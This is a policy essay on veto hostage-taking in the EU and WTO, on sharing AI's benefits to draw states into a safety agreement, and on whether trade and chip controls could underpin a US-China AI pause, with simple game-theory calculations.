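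Prime Minister Viktor Orbán argued that the EU should aid Ukraine from outside the common budget and should not commit to four years of aid. But his political director had said before the summit that Hungary could lift its veto if the EU released the rest of Hungary's money. Officials rarely state such a link openly, and his statement makes this a clearer case of hostage-taking than Brazil's. Orbán may still have objected to the plan itself.

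The threat was weak because the other 26 governments were preparing to fund Ukraine without Hungary. A veto would have made the aid harder to arrange, but Hungary would have lost goodwill it needed to recover its own funds. In February 2024 Orbán accepted the plan in return for a yearly debate and a possible review after two years. The other leaders did not release the rest of Hungary's frozen money in exchange.

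### Separating the issues, or settling one early

Unbundling prevents hostage-taking by letting states adopt each part of a package separately. The Soviet Union did this after the Reykjavik summit, when it agreed to settle the issue of intermediate-range missiles without a deal on missile defence. But unbundling also means states can no longer trade concessions between the parts. If WTO members had treated the ban on duties entirely separately, Brazil would have lost a way to press for farm reform, and other countries would have lost the American offers that came with the ban.

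An early agreement puts one part of a package into effect while talks on the rest continue. This gives a state whose priority comes later good reason to worry, as the customs dispute shows. Suppose exporters' governments gain 6 a year from a customs agreement and would have to give up 4 a year in a later food settlement. Once the customs rules are permanent, those governments are best off if they never agree to a food settlement.

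Negotiators could make the customs rules expire after three years unless members settle the food issue first. The exporters' governments would then have to give up 4 a year to keep 6. But an expiry date would create another opportunity for hostage-taking, because India could wait until the date was near and then raise its demands.

### Changing deadlines and what happens by default

Deadlines can force a decision, but they also let a blocker predict when its consent will be most valuable. India refused consent on the last day for adopting the customs protocol. In Yaoundé, time ran out while the United States and Brazil still disagreed. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) reproduces part of a paper in which Cameroon, the host, says that at the last four conferences most ministers left after about two days, before decision-making began. Cameroon suggests reserving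 ministers' time for questions that need a political decision.

A deadline works best if missing it hurts the blocker. The American deadline in May did not change Brazil's position because Brazil could accept the ban ending. Washington might have had more leverage if the ban had continued until members agreed to end it. This is probably why both sides cared so much about how long the ban would last. Renewing a ban every two years gives an objector five chances in a decade to ask for something in return. A permanent ban removes those chances, but it also takes away the chance for a country harmed by new technology to reconsider.

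The EU changed a default of this kind in December 2025. It had frozen about 210 billion euros of Russian state assets under sanctions that members had to renew unanimously every six months, so any government could threaten to release the money by vetoing the renewal. The EU replaced this arrangement with an indefinite freeze under emergency economic powers, which require only a qualified majority. Hungary said the change was unlawful. The new arrangement protects the freeze from a single veto, but it may encourage governments to stretch emergency powers whenever a veto is inconvenient.

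The WTO's dispute system also limits vetoes. On 24 November 2026 the United States blocked Brazil's request for a panel to judge the new American tariffs. Under the rules it cannot block a second request by itself, and Brazil can make one at the next meeting, on 17 December. The one-time block gives the two governments time to negotiate without letting either prevent a hearing. States accepted this limit before they knew which side of future cases they would be on, and they are less likely to accept one during a dispute.

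### Voting

Majority voting prevents a single state from vetoing a decision. In many fields, the EU can adopt laws with the support of 55 percent of its members representing 65 percent of its population. Outvoted governments usually comply because they accept EU law and want to keep the other benefits of membership. Foreign policy and long-term budgets still mostly require unanimity, and a state that profits from its veto can keep it because changing that rule also requires unanimity.

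States can also move a text to a body that decides by vote. In 1996 India prevented the Conference on Disarmament from adopting the nuclear test-ban treaty, so Australia and others took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by a large majority. But the vote could not make India join, and the treaty takes effect only after 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force.

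### Plurilateral agreements

In a plurilateral agreement, willing members go ahead without the blocker. DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026) announced during the Yaoundé conference that 66 WTO members, covering about 70 percent of world trade, would apply digital trade rules among themselves, including a ban on digital duties. Members had twice prevented the group from adding the agreement to the WTO's treaty. insider.gr's *ΠΟΕ*, a Greek news report, cites a senior European diplomat who called the decision a strong message to India and others that use consensus to block progress.

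The E-Commerce Agreement will take effect once 45 participants have accepted it, which they plan to achieve by mid-2027 (eTrade for all, *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*). The group has since grown to 67, and Switzerland is consulting on ratification until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, 2026, *WTO: New agreement on digital trade*). The United States, India and Brazil are not taking part.

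The participants want the WTO's director-general to receive their ratifications and its secretariat to support the agreement, including in disputes. Other members object. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a long debate in July. Pakistan said it had no problem with the agreement's content but opposed the use of WTO institutions without members' consent. India asked what the institutional basis was, and the United States said the deal was not a WTO agreement. China and Singapore defended the arrangements. The director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, argued that international law allowed her role and no WTO rule prevented it, but she urged the participants to settle the matter with the other members.

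Jane Kelsey, a law professor and critic of the agreement, makes a similar objection in a Third World Network article. She says that adopting the agreement outside the WTO would have been relatively uncontroversial, but that the participants are passing it off as a WTO instrument and the director-general has no mandate to help them.

The objectors reasonably argue that the consensus requirement loses much of its force if any group can use the organisation's staff and name after failing to get consensus. The participants can answer that their agreement binds nobody else, and that one member should not be able to stop 67 others from cooperating. An agreement wholly outside the WTO would avoid the quarrel, but its members would have to pay for their own secretariat and dispute system.

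Plurilateral agreements have other drawbacks. Trade rules may differ between groups of countries, and Dmitry Grozoubinski of the Geneva Trade Platform has warned of a "spaghetti bowl" of overlapping deals, AsiaOne reports. A firm selling software in 30 countries might have to check several sets of rules. As with critical-mass agreements, outsiders may free ride and participants may lose interest in the blocker's priorities.

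### Is blocking a weak state's only leverage?

Defenders of the veto argue that poorer countries have little else to bargain with. They cannot threaten to close a large market, and richer states often ignore their priorities. The farm talks support this view, since three conferences have passed without a result while large groups of members have reached agreements on digital trade and investment. Insider.gr reports that India opposes the investment agreement because it worries that its bargaining power will weaken.

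This is a good argument for letting states refuse deals that harm them, but a weaker defence of hostage-taking, which often hurts other poor countries. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up as it ought to be* (2026) counts 131 participants in the investment agreement, or 79 percent of the WTO's members. They have tried 12 times to add it to the WTO's rules, but other members have blocked every attempt. India did so alone at least once. Forty of the participants belong to the African, Caribbean and Pacific group, including Malawi, Niger and Sierra Leone, which are much poorer than India.

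Yet in October 2026 the same group warned that plurilateral agreements should not become a fallback whenever consensus fails. Trade β Blog considers this inconsistent, but the warning may reflect a sensible fear. A small country can want this investment agreement and still worry about what larger states would do if such agreements became easy to adopt.

Blocking also gives fragile leverage, because it works only while the other side needs the blocker's consent. India succeeded in 2014 partly because members wanted one customs agreement for everyone and could satisfy India without giving up much. Brazil failed in 2026 because the United States already had most of what it wanted through other agreements. Each failed attempt gives powerful states another reason to build arrangements that no outsider can veto, and the weakest countries have the least influence over those.

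One compromise would keep the veto but require an objecting government to explain how the item itself would harm its interests. That would make open demands for unrelated concessions more embarrassing and help others offer changes that meet the objection. But a determined government could usually find a respectable reason. Brazil could point to AI and 3D printing, and other members still could not tell how much of its objection was about agriculture.

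## Could sharing AI's benefits bring more states into a safety agreement?

Companies in only a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, build the most advanced AI models, but many other countries could undermine an agreement to build them safely. A developer that finds the rules at home too strict could train its next model in a country with cheap electricity and no such rules. A government with no AI industry could buy advanced chips and resell them to a state that refused to join.

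States outside a safety agreement have limited reason to sign. If the agreement prevents a disaster, they are safer whether or not they joined, so they can free ride. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) adds that some may stay out for fear of holding back their own AI industries. Several proposals would therefore reserve some of AI's benefits for states that accept the safety rules.

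### What these states would promise

Suppose Midland builds no frontier AI but has spare hydroelectric power, and a foreign developer wants to put a data centre there. Taking the main proposals together, Midland would make four promises:

- Developers may train powerful models in Midland only if they meet the agreed safety standards.
- Owners of large data centres must report who uses them.
- Nobody may pass advanced chips or dangerous models to states outside the agreement.
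- Foreign experts may check that Midland enforces these rules.

A country with no large data centres would give up very little by making these promises. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would give up more, since both are working with the United States on large data centres. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends continuing those partnerships with security safeguards and making sure the two countries do not overtake the United States in computing power. No export control would work without the Netherlands and Taiwan, because one Dutch company makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips and one Taiwanese company makes about 90 percent of those chips.

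The states whose promises matter most for safety are mostly rich, whereas most plans for sharing AI's benefits are meant for poor countries. Subsidised health software might please a low-income government that was never likely to host a frontier developer, but it would not persuade a Gulf state to turn down a data centre worth billions.

### Certification and "Chips for Peace"

Robert Trager and colleagues published an early design in 2023 that relies mainly on trade. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) describe it in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals. A new International AI Organisation would set standards and certify the states that enforce them. Firms would need a licence to train any model that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union's AI Act treats a model as a systemic risk. Companies that rent out computing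 power could refuse to serve unlicensed firms. To keep its certificate, a state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

An uncertified Midland would lose little if only a few small countries took part, but it could lose most of its AI suppliers and customers if the United States and China both did. Scholefield and colleagues note that Trager's team drew on a study of past treaties, which found them more effective when they concerned trade or finance and had ways to enforce their terms. That finding is weak support for adding trade penalties to a safety treaty, since trade agreements may succeed mainly because governments already want the trade.

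O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adds rewards to the penalties. He took the name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology. Members would make three commitments:

1. They would regulate frontier AI at home, under common standards that cover only catastrophic risks.
2. The states that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South.
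3. They would use export controls and other measures to keep non-members from developing or acquiring high-risk models.

The benefits would compensate members for following the rules, and the export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting members. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. O'Keefe thinks the United States and its allies could carry out this threat because they contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

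O'Keefe is less specific about the rewards. Recipients could choose from subsidised models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training and cash, but he does not say how much they would get. He admits that nobody yet knows what an attractive and fair scheme would look like, and wants recipients to take the lead in designing it. The plan is loosely based on the nuclear non-proliferation bargain, though he acknowledges that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Cutting off a country's chips would therefore also hurt its hospitals, banks and universities.

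### Different reasons for sharing

Dennis and colleagues describe options for sharing AI's benefits but don't design a treaty. They define benefit sharing as any effort to support and speed up international access to those benefits. Governments and companies could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money made from AI. They might do so to help poorer countries grow, to let those countries develop and regulate technology for themselves, or to serve a foreign-policy goal such as winning support for safety rules.

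These motives can conflict. A supplier that wants leverage will prefer to offer a service it can switch off, while a recipient that wants independence will prefer chips and trained engineers it can keep.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues), published by Oxford's AI governance group in December 2025, defines benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's gains "under conditions of safety". Giving every government an unprotected copy of a model that could help design a weapon might count as benefit sharing under the first definition, but not under this one. The framework's three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what recipient countries need before they can use what they are offered.

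Incentives of this kind recur in treaty proposals, but few proposals develop them far. Scholefield and colleagues identify three types: a joint research project, shared technology and resources, and trade restrictions. They do not count how many proposals include each type, but of the 11 proposals for international agreements listed in their introduction, their discussion of incentives cites four for a joint laboratory and only Trager's for the other two types. The laboratories are usually meant to be the only place where anyone may build models above a certain size, and are not mainly rewards.

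### Comparing what members could share

A benefit works best as an incentive if members can deliver it when promised, keep it from outsiders and withdraw it after a breach. It also should not spread the capabilities that the agreement is meant to control.

| Benefit | Can members withhold it? | Can they withdraw it? | Can they deliver it on time? | Is it safe to share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | Future payments only | Yes, if legislatures approve it | Mostly |
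| AI services, such as a diagnostic tool | Yes, unless others offer similar tools | Yes, at once | Yes, where people have internet access | Yes, for narrow tools |
| Model access through the developer's servers | Yes, unless a similar model is free | Yes, at once | Yes | Fairly, with monitoring |
| A copy of the model itself | Only until somebody leaks it | No | Yes | No, if the model is dangerous |
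| Computing power rented over the internet | Yes | Yes, at once | Fairly quickly | Fairly, with monitoring |
| Chips delivered to the country | Yes, while suppliers are few | No, only later deliveries | Slowly | Less so |
| A stake in a joint project | Yes | Votes, but not knowledge | Very slowly | Depends on what partners see |

Money is the most flexible benefit, because recipients can spend it on AI or on anything else. It would also appeal to countries that lack the infrastructure to use AI, and about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access. But donors have a poor record on aid. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7 percent of national income on it, and in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that target. A government offered a share of AI profits in ten years would have good reason to doubt that it would ever receive the money. Members could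 reassure it by paying several years' money in advance into a fund that releases a portion after each successful inspection.

Narrow AI services are the safest technology to share because a tool that detects crop disease, for example, cannot easily be turned into a weapon. General models are more valuable and more dangerous, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests and cut off users. The developer loses these controls once it hands over the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned.

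The same contrast applies to computing power. Suppose Midland receives computing power worth 3 a year, and could gain 4 by secretly letting an unlicensed developer use it. If Midland rents the computing power, members can cut it off after a breach. With the discount factor of 0.6 used earlier, losing 3 in every later year is equivalent to losing 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 today, which is more than the gain of 4, so Midland complies. If Midland owns the chips, it keeps them after a breach and loses only future upgrades. If those are worth 1 a year, the penalty is only 1.5, so Midland cheats.

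O'Keefe warns that a state might leave the agreement and take the shared chips and models with it. Members could deliver chips in small batches, so that Midland always has more to gain from the next delivery. Engineers may also find ways to build limits into the chips, but Dennis and colleagues think this needs substantial further research. Delivery is slow in any case, because a country needs power lines, buildings and engineers before it can use thousands of chips.

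A state with a stake in a joint project could get research posts, a share of the results and a vote. For instance, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the two leading countries back a single laboratory. Smaller states would probably get a minor role in any such project, and an expelled state would keep what its scientists had learned.

Giving a state a vote on the rules costs less than giving it a laboratory, and it spreads no technology. A vote could matter a lot to governments that have had no say so far. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations report that found 118 countries took part in none of the seven non-UN international AI initiatives it examined. But every additional vote slows decisions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would start with only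 the United States and China on its governing council, and might add other states with power or specific leverage over AI. That approach might give a seat to Taiwan but probably not to Malawi.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing. Power sharing changes the balance between the giver and the recipient. Cheap access to a monitored model is benefit sharing, while a veto over how the United States uses its best model would be power sharing. Offers may fall short partly because frontier states would rather share benefits, while a state that could become a serious AI power may give up that chance only for a share of control.

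On these tests, rented computing power and monitored model access are the best incentives, because members keep control of the technology and can withdraw access quickly. Both work only if recipients cannot get something similar elsewhere.

### Free models and rival suppliers

Anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's permission. If an open model is nearly as good as the one reserved for members, a state loses little by staying outside the agreement.

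Suppose the latest frontier model is worth 10 a year to Midland, and a free model is worth 0.5 less for each month it lags behind. If the lag is seven months, the free model is worth 6.5, so members-only access to the latest model adds 3.5. If Midland loses 3 a year by keeping its safety promises, it joins the agreement. If the lag falls to four months, access adds only 2 and Midland stays out. The offer works only if the lag is at least six months.

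Dennis and colleagues, using evidence from 2024, judged the best open models to be relatively close to the best closed ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) measures a different gap, putting American models around seven months ahead of China's. The two gaps are connected because a Chinese company can release its models openly. If China's best developer did so as soon as its best model was ready, open models could not be much more than seven months behind the best closed ones, though a three-month wait could make that ten.

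The value of a lead also depends on the task. A model from last year may be good enough to translate health leaflets, but a bank defending itself against attackers who use the newest models may need the newest model too. Members-only access is therefore likely to appeal more to states that worry about cyberattacks than to states that mainly want better public services.

Open models weaken an offer of computing power less than an offer of model access. Midland can download a model for free, but it still needs chips to run the model for millions of people. Better open models may make chips more valuable to Midland, because it could do more with them. This is a reason to build the incentive around computing power instead of model access, provided that Midland rents the computing power.

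Rival suppliers threaten both offers. Suppose the American package is worth 6 to Midland but requires safety promises that reduce its gain by 3, while China offers technology worth 4 with no such conditions. Midland takes the Chinese offer, which leaves it with 4 instead of 3. The United States could raise the value of its package above 7, but China could then raise its own. Midland would benefit from the bidding, and each side would be tempted to compete by dropping safety terms.

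O'Keefe expects China to compete by offering technology on more permissive terms. He also says Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened if China succeeded in building its own chip industry and was not a member. China is already competing for the same partners. Its Global AI Governance Initiative lists shared benefits among its principles, and it has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A chip-based agreement led by one side is therefore probably a temporary solution. It would be much stronger if both leading suppliers attached the same safety conditions to their exports.

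CNAS suggests that the United States compete by offering useful AI applications, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. This could also help safety, since a country with access to good AI services has less reason to build a large data centre. But governments that want independence may see the offer as a way to keep them as customers.

### Why recipients may be wary

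A supplier can enforce the agreement by threatening to withdraw a benefit, but the same threat gives it power over the recipient. Suppose Midland moves its tax offices and hospitals onto a foreign AI system that saves it 3 a year. After five years it has dismissed the staff and scrapped the software it used before, so losing the system would cost it 8 in the first year. The prospect of that loss makes Midland less likely to break the safety rules, but it also lets the supplier demand unrelated concessions, such as a fishing agreement or a vote at the United Nations.

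Dennis and colleagues describe a harsher version, in which a frontier state restricts technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offers to lift the restriction in return for concessions. This is a threat by the baseline test used earlier. In January 2025, ChatGPT was available in all but a handful of countries. If Washington made that access depend on joining a safety treaty, states that refused would be worse off than before. Refusing an offer of cheaper access, or of an unreleased model, would leave them no worse off.

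The supplier may also change its mind. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an American rule that sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced chips. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes got no chips, and most countries were in between. The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration had already signalled plans to repeal it. A government that had rewritten its laws to qualify for better treatment under such a rule could have found that treatment no longer available.

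Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that earlier schemes give poorer countries little reason for trust. Those countries have shared genetic material for medical research but often have not received fair access to the resulting products. They have also gained little from space technology, despite the principle that space exploration should benefit everyone. The Law of the Sea's promise of seabed income has so far been just as disappointing.

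Export controls add to the distrust. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a group of mostly Chinese experts, argues that these controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate on safety. The group has an interest in criticising controls aimed at China, but other governments may share its view.

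Better terms could reduce the risk of dependence while keeping the penalty for unsafe conduct. The agreement could allow suppliers to cut off a member only after independent inspectors had confirmed a breach of the safety rules, and require several months' notice before they cut off essential public services. Several suppliers could guarantee each other's commitments, so that a quarrel with one would not leave Midland without service. These protections would weaken the penalty a little by delaying it, but without them the most careful governments may not join.

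Wiaterek and Snoeij think countries with large markets could also bargain for better terms. Their example is India, which they describe as OpenAI's second-largest market and the largest open market for technology companies. India could demand local computing power or training in return for access to its customers, perhaps on behalf of other countries too. Smaller countries would have to negotiate as a group to get similar terms.

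### Promises that companies would have to keep

A government can ban a company from selling its products abroad more easily than it can make the company give them away. The United States can refuse to license chip exports to Midland, but it has no comparable routine power to make OpenAI serve Midland at half price. It would have to buy the service itself, tax AI companies to pay for it, or pass a new law.

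In early 2025 a standard ChatGPT subscription cost 20 dollars a month everywhere, which was more than a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Many digital companies charge less in poorer countries, but Dennis and colleagues found no leading AI developer that did. Developers may be unwilling to lower prices if they are already losing money, and customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price.

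Voluntary promises to share profits are also fragile. The proposed Windfall Clause would have AI companies pledge part of their profits above a very high threshold before they know whether they will reach it. Making the pledge costs them little at that stage, but keeping it may be very expensive. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop this arrangement to attract investment. Anthropic's legal form allows it to weigh the public interest against its shareholders' interests but does not require it to give away profits.

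Public funding has been modest so far. The US export bank approved nearly $8 million in financing for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023, and a later American-led partnership pledged $100 million. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power to train a single frontier model may cost $1 billion by 2027. At that cost, the $100 million pledge would cover a tenth of one training run.

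A credible agreement would therefore need contracts with the companies as well as promises from their governments. For example, the United States could buy a fixed amount of computing time several years in advance and assign it to members. Midland would then depend on a prepaid contract instead of next year's budget or a company's goodwill.

### Sharing without conditions

Some benefits are worth sharing even with states that make no safety commitments in return. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could improve their health care, schools and harvests. Many of them live in countries with no realistic prospect of hosting a frontier developer. If a country has no large data centres, denying it a diagnostic tool because its parliament hasn't passed a law on them would harm patients without making anyone safer.

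Sharing can also protect the giver. If Midland's hospitals detect a new disease early, Lowland has more time to prepare. The United States already gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. Making these warnings conditional would be self-defeating, because a collision scatters debris that threatens everyone's satellites.

Dennis and colleagues recommend starting now with low-risk measures, such as internet infrastructure and AI tools for specific development problems. They expect these projects to build trust and teach governments how to run larger schemes. A state that has received what it was promised has more reason to believe the next offer.

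The main argument against unconditional sharing is that members cannot use a benefit as a reward once everyone has it. This matters mostly for advanced chips and the newest models, which the important host states want and which can be dangerous in the wrong hands. Internet cables and crop-disease tools would not have persuaded those states to join anyway, so governments could share them freely and still make access to chips and models conditional on safety.

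## Could trade and chips hold a US-China AI agreement together?

A smaller state may sign an AI safety agreement to get computing power it could not otherwise afford. The United States and China can build their own, so an agreement between them needs other incentives, and trade is the obvious candidate. American firms design the most advanced AI chips, and China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in cars, electronics and weapons. If either government broke a promise about AI, the other could therefore hurt its industries. In 2026 the two presidents discussed AI and trade at the same summits, though they may not have linked the issues.

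### What the leaders agreed

The clearest recent exchange between the two governments was over trade and export controls, not AI safety. In October 2025 China imposed sweeping controls on rare-earth exports, and President Trump responded by announcing a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. He and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of the month. According to AFP's *Fentanyl, beans and Ukraine* (2025), China suspended its controls for a year. In return, the United States suspended a rule extending its export blacklist to affiliates of blacklisted companies, also for a year.

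The two sides described even this deal differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) presented it as a commitment to "effectively eliminate" China's controls, while China's commerce ministry confirmed only the suspension. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) reports that Xi named AI as a possible area of cooperation. The US trade representative said the presidents had not specifically discussed Nvidia's advanced Blackwell AI chips.

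Trump and Xi met three more times by November 2026.

| Meeting in 2026 | Trade | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of farm goods a year | Nothing in the American list of results |
| Washington, September | China to buy at least 10 million tonnes of coal in 2027 and again in 2028; plans for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods each way | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
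| Shenzhen, November | Trump sought more farm sales | Statements on human control and "joint guardrails" |

The May results come from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), and the September trade terms come from Business Standard's *US says China agreed to buy 10 million tonnes of coal* (2026). The governments also extended their trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

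The AI results are limited. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI), Berkowitz (2026) notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the new channel or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites analysts who thought the September summit mattered, despite producing no major breakthrough, because its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

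After Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That would go further than the November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account in Global Times (2026) says Xi called for AI to remain under human control and does not mention military decisions. Both governments evidently endorse the general principle, but only Bessent's account supports the military commitment.

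The guardrails are even vaguer. HuffPost Greece reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. The next day he told reporters that the two countries would write joint guardrails, but he did not give a timetable or say what the guardrails would contain or how they would be applied, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

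### Did either government make AI depend on trade?

Public accounts of the September summit list coal, tariffs and the AI dialogue without describing any of them as a condition of another. The May summit produced a large trade deal, but the American account mentions no AI commitment, so China's purchases did not have to wait for progress on AI. The governments also handle trade and AI through separate institutions. Their new Board of Trade covers "non-sensitive" goods, which presumably excludes advanced chips.

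An American chip rule unintentionally tested whether the issues were linked. The United States already limited shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to close that gap. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if a data centre later starts renting them to such a company.

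Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to it, but Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety at the meeting. If China had made such cooperation conditional on access to chips, this would have been an obvious time to withhold it.

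The American side does not seem to have used the chip rule as leverage either. The Treasury led preparations for the AI incident channel and, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), wrote and directed the chip rule with the National Security Council. The same officials could easily have offered to delay the rule in return for more from China on the channel. Instead, Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement on human control.

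On the public evidence, the presidents discussed AI and trade together without making one conditional on the other, although a secret condition is possible, as Nixon's hidden textile deal with Japan shows. The talks were also an easy test of whether China would cooperate on AI without linkage, because it gives up very little by talking about safety. It would give up far more by promising to stop training more powerful models, and might well demand chips or tariff relief in return.

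### Chips and rare earths as bargaining assets

China has already used rare earths as leverage, obtaining relief from an American export control within weeks of restricting them. Chips would be a less suitable American reward for restraint than coal or aircraft, even though they look like the natural counterpart to rare earths. If Washington sold China better chips in return for a pause in AI development, China could advance faster whenever the pause ended or broke down.

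Trump has shown little interest in such a sale. Berkowitz reports that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. On 20 November he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though China would then make its own. Bessent said keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computer systems.

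The older chips may not be much of a reward either. Bessent said the H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese firms had ordered few of them while they built their own supply. He also thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If both statements are right, Beijing is accepting worse chips to stop depending on American ones, and offering more H200 licences would win little restraint. Offering Blackwell chips or the machines for making advanced chips might win more, but these would also speed up Chinese AI the most.

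China has long objected that American export controls stretch the idea of national security to hold back Chinese industry. He Weiwen, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to address the friction it had introduced. On this view, an American offer to relax the November rule would return something China had a week earlier, so it would be closer to a threat under the baseline test for telling offers from threats.

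Both kinds of leverage also weaken with use. US export controls encourage China to build its own chips, and each rare-earth scare encourages other countries to open mines and refineries. In September the two governments were still discussing American worries about rare-earth supplies, nearly a year after the White House announced an end to China's rare-earth controls.

### A pause that gets harder to keep

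The most demanding proposals would have the two countries stop improving their best AI for several years. Under one plan, from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses game theory to study how long two rivals could maintain such a pause.

In Gan's model, one country leads and the other follows six months behind. Each can pause or advance. Surviving is worth 1 to a country, and sole control of the technology is worth another 4. If both pause or both advance, each expects half of that 4. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

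| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspections both race and get 1.0.

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation. If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheater gets only 1.0 instead of 3.2. With a 32 percent chance of discovery, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying.

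Inspectors need to catch cheating before the follower overtakes the leader's frozen AI, which gets harder as the pause goes on. Gan assumes both countries keep adding chips for other purposes, doubling their computing power every six months. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, but one that waits two years needs less than six. Inspectors then have half as long to reach the same 32 percent, so they must work about twice as intensively.

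| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspection, to each country | Payoff from the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Because racing is worth 1.0, neither country would pay for enough inspection after about 19 months. The gap between their AI systems would not have changed by then, so negotiators who counted only the visible gap would have a false sense of security.

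The model also shows a drawback of offering chips as a reward. Gan's follower starts with little computing power and makes most of its progress by learning from the leader's discoveries, which stops helping once it draws level. With as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, even without learning anything from the leader, and at the assumed cost of inspection the two would never agree to pause. Export controls slow the follower, but only modestly. Gan represents limits on hardware by halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends it to 14.9 months, so guarding research secrets may help more than withholding chips.

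Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and the results are sensitive to them. The model treats overtaking the frozen frontier as a decisive gain, although in the same calculations the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. A breach is therefore worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If a race is far more dangerous, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather fall behind than restart, so its threat to restart fails until about six months of safety research have made racing less deadly. A pause is then sustainable only between months 6 and 10.

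### What losing trade would change

Gan's game leaves out trade, but trade is easy to add. Suppose a country that inspectors catch cheating also loses trade worth 0.6. Getting caught is then worth 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so inspectors need only a 25 percent chance of catching a breach. The same logic applies if, for example, a lasting military advantage raises the payoff of an undetected breach from 3.2 to 6.

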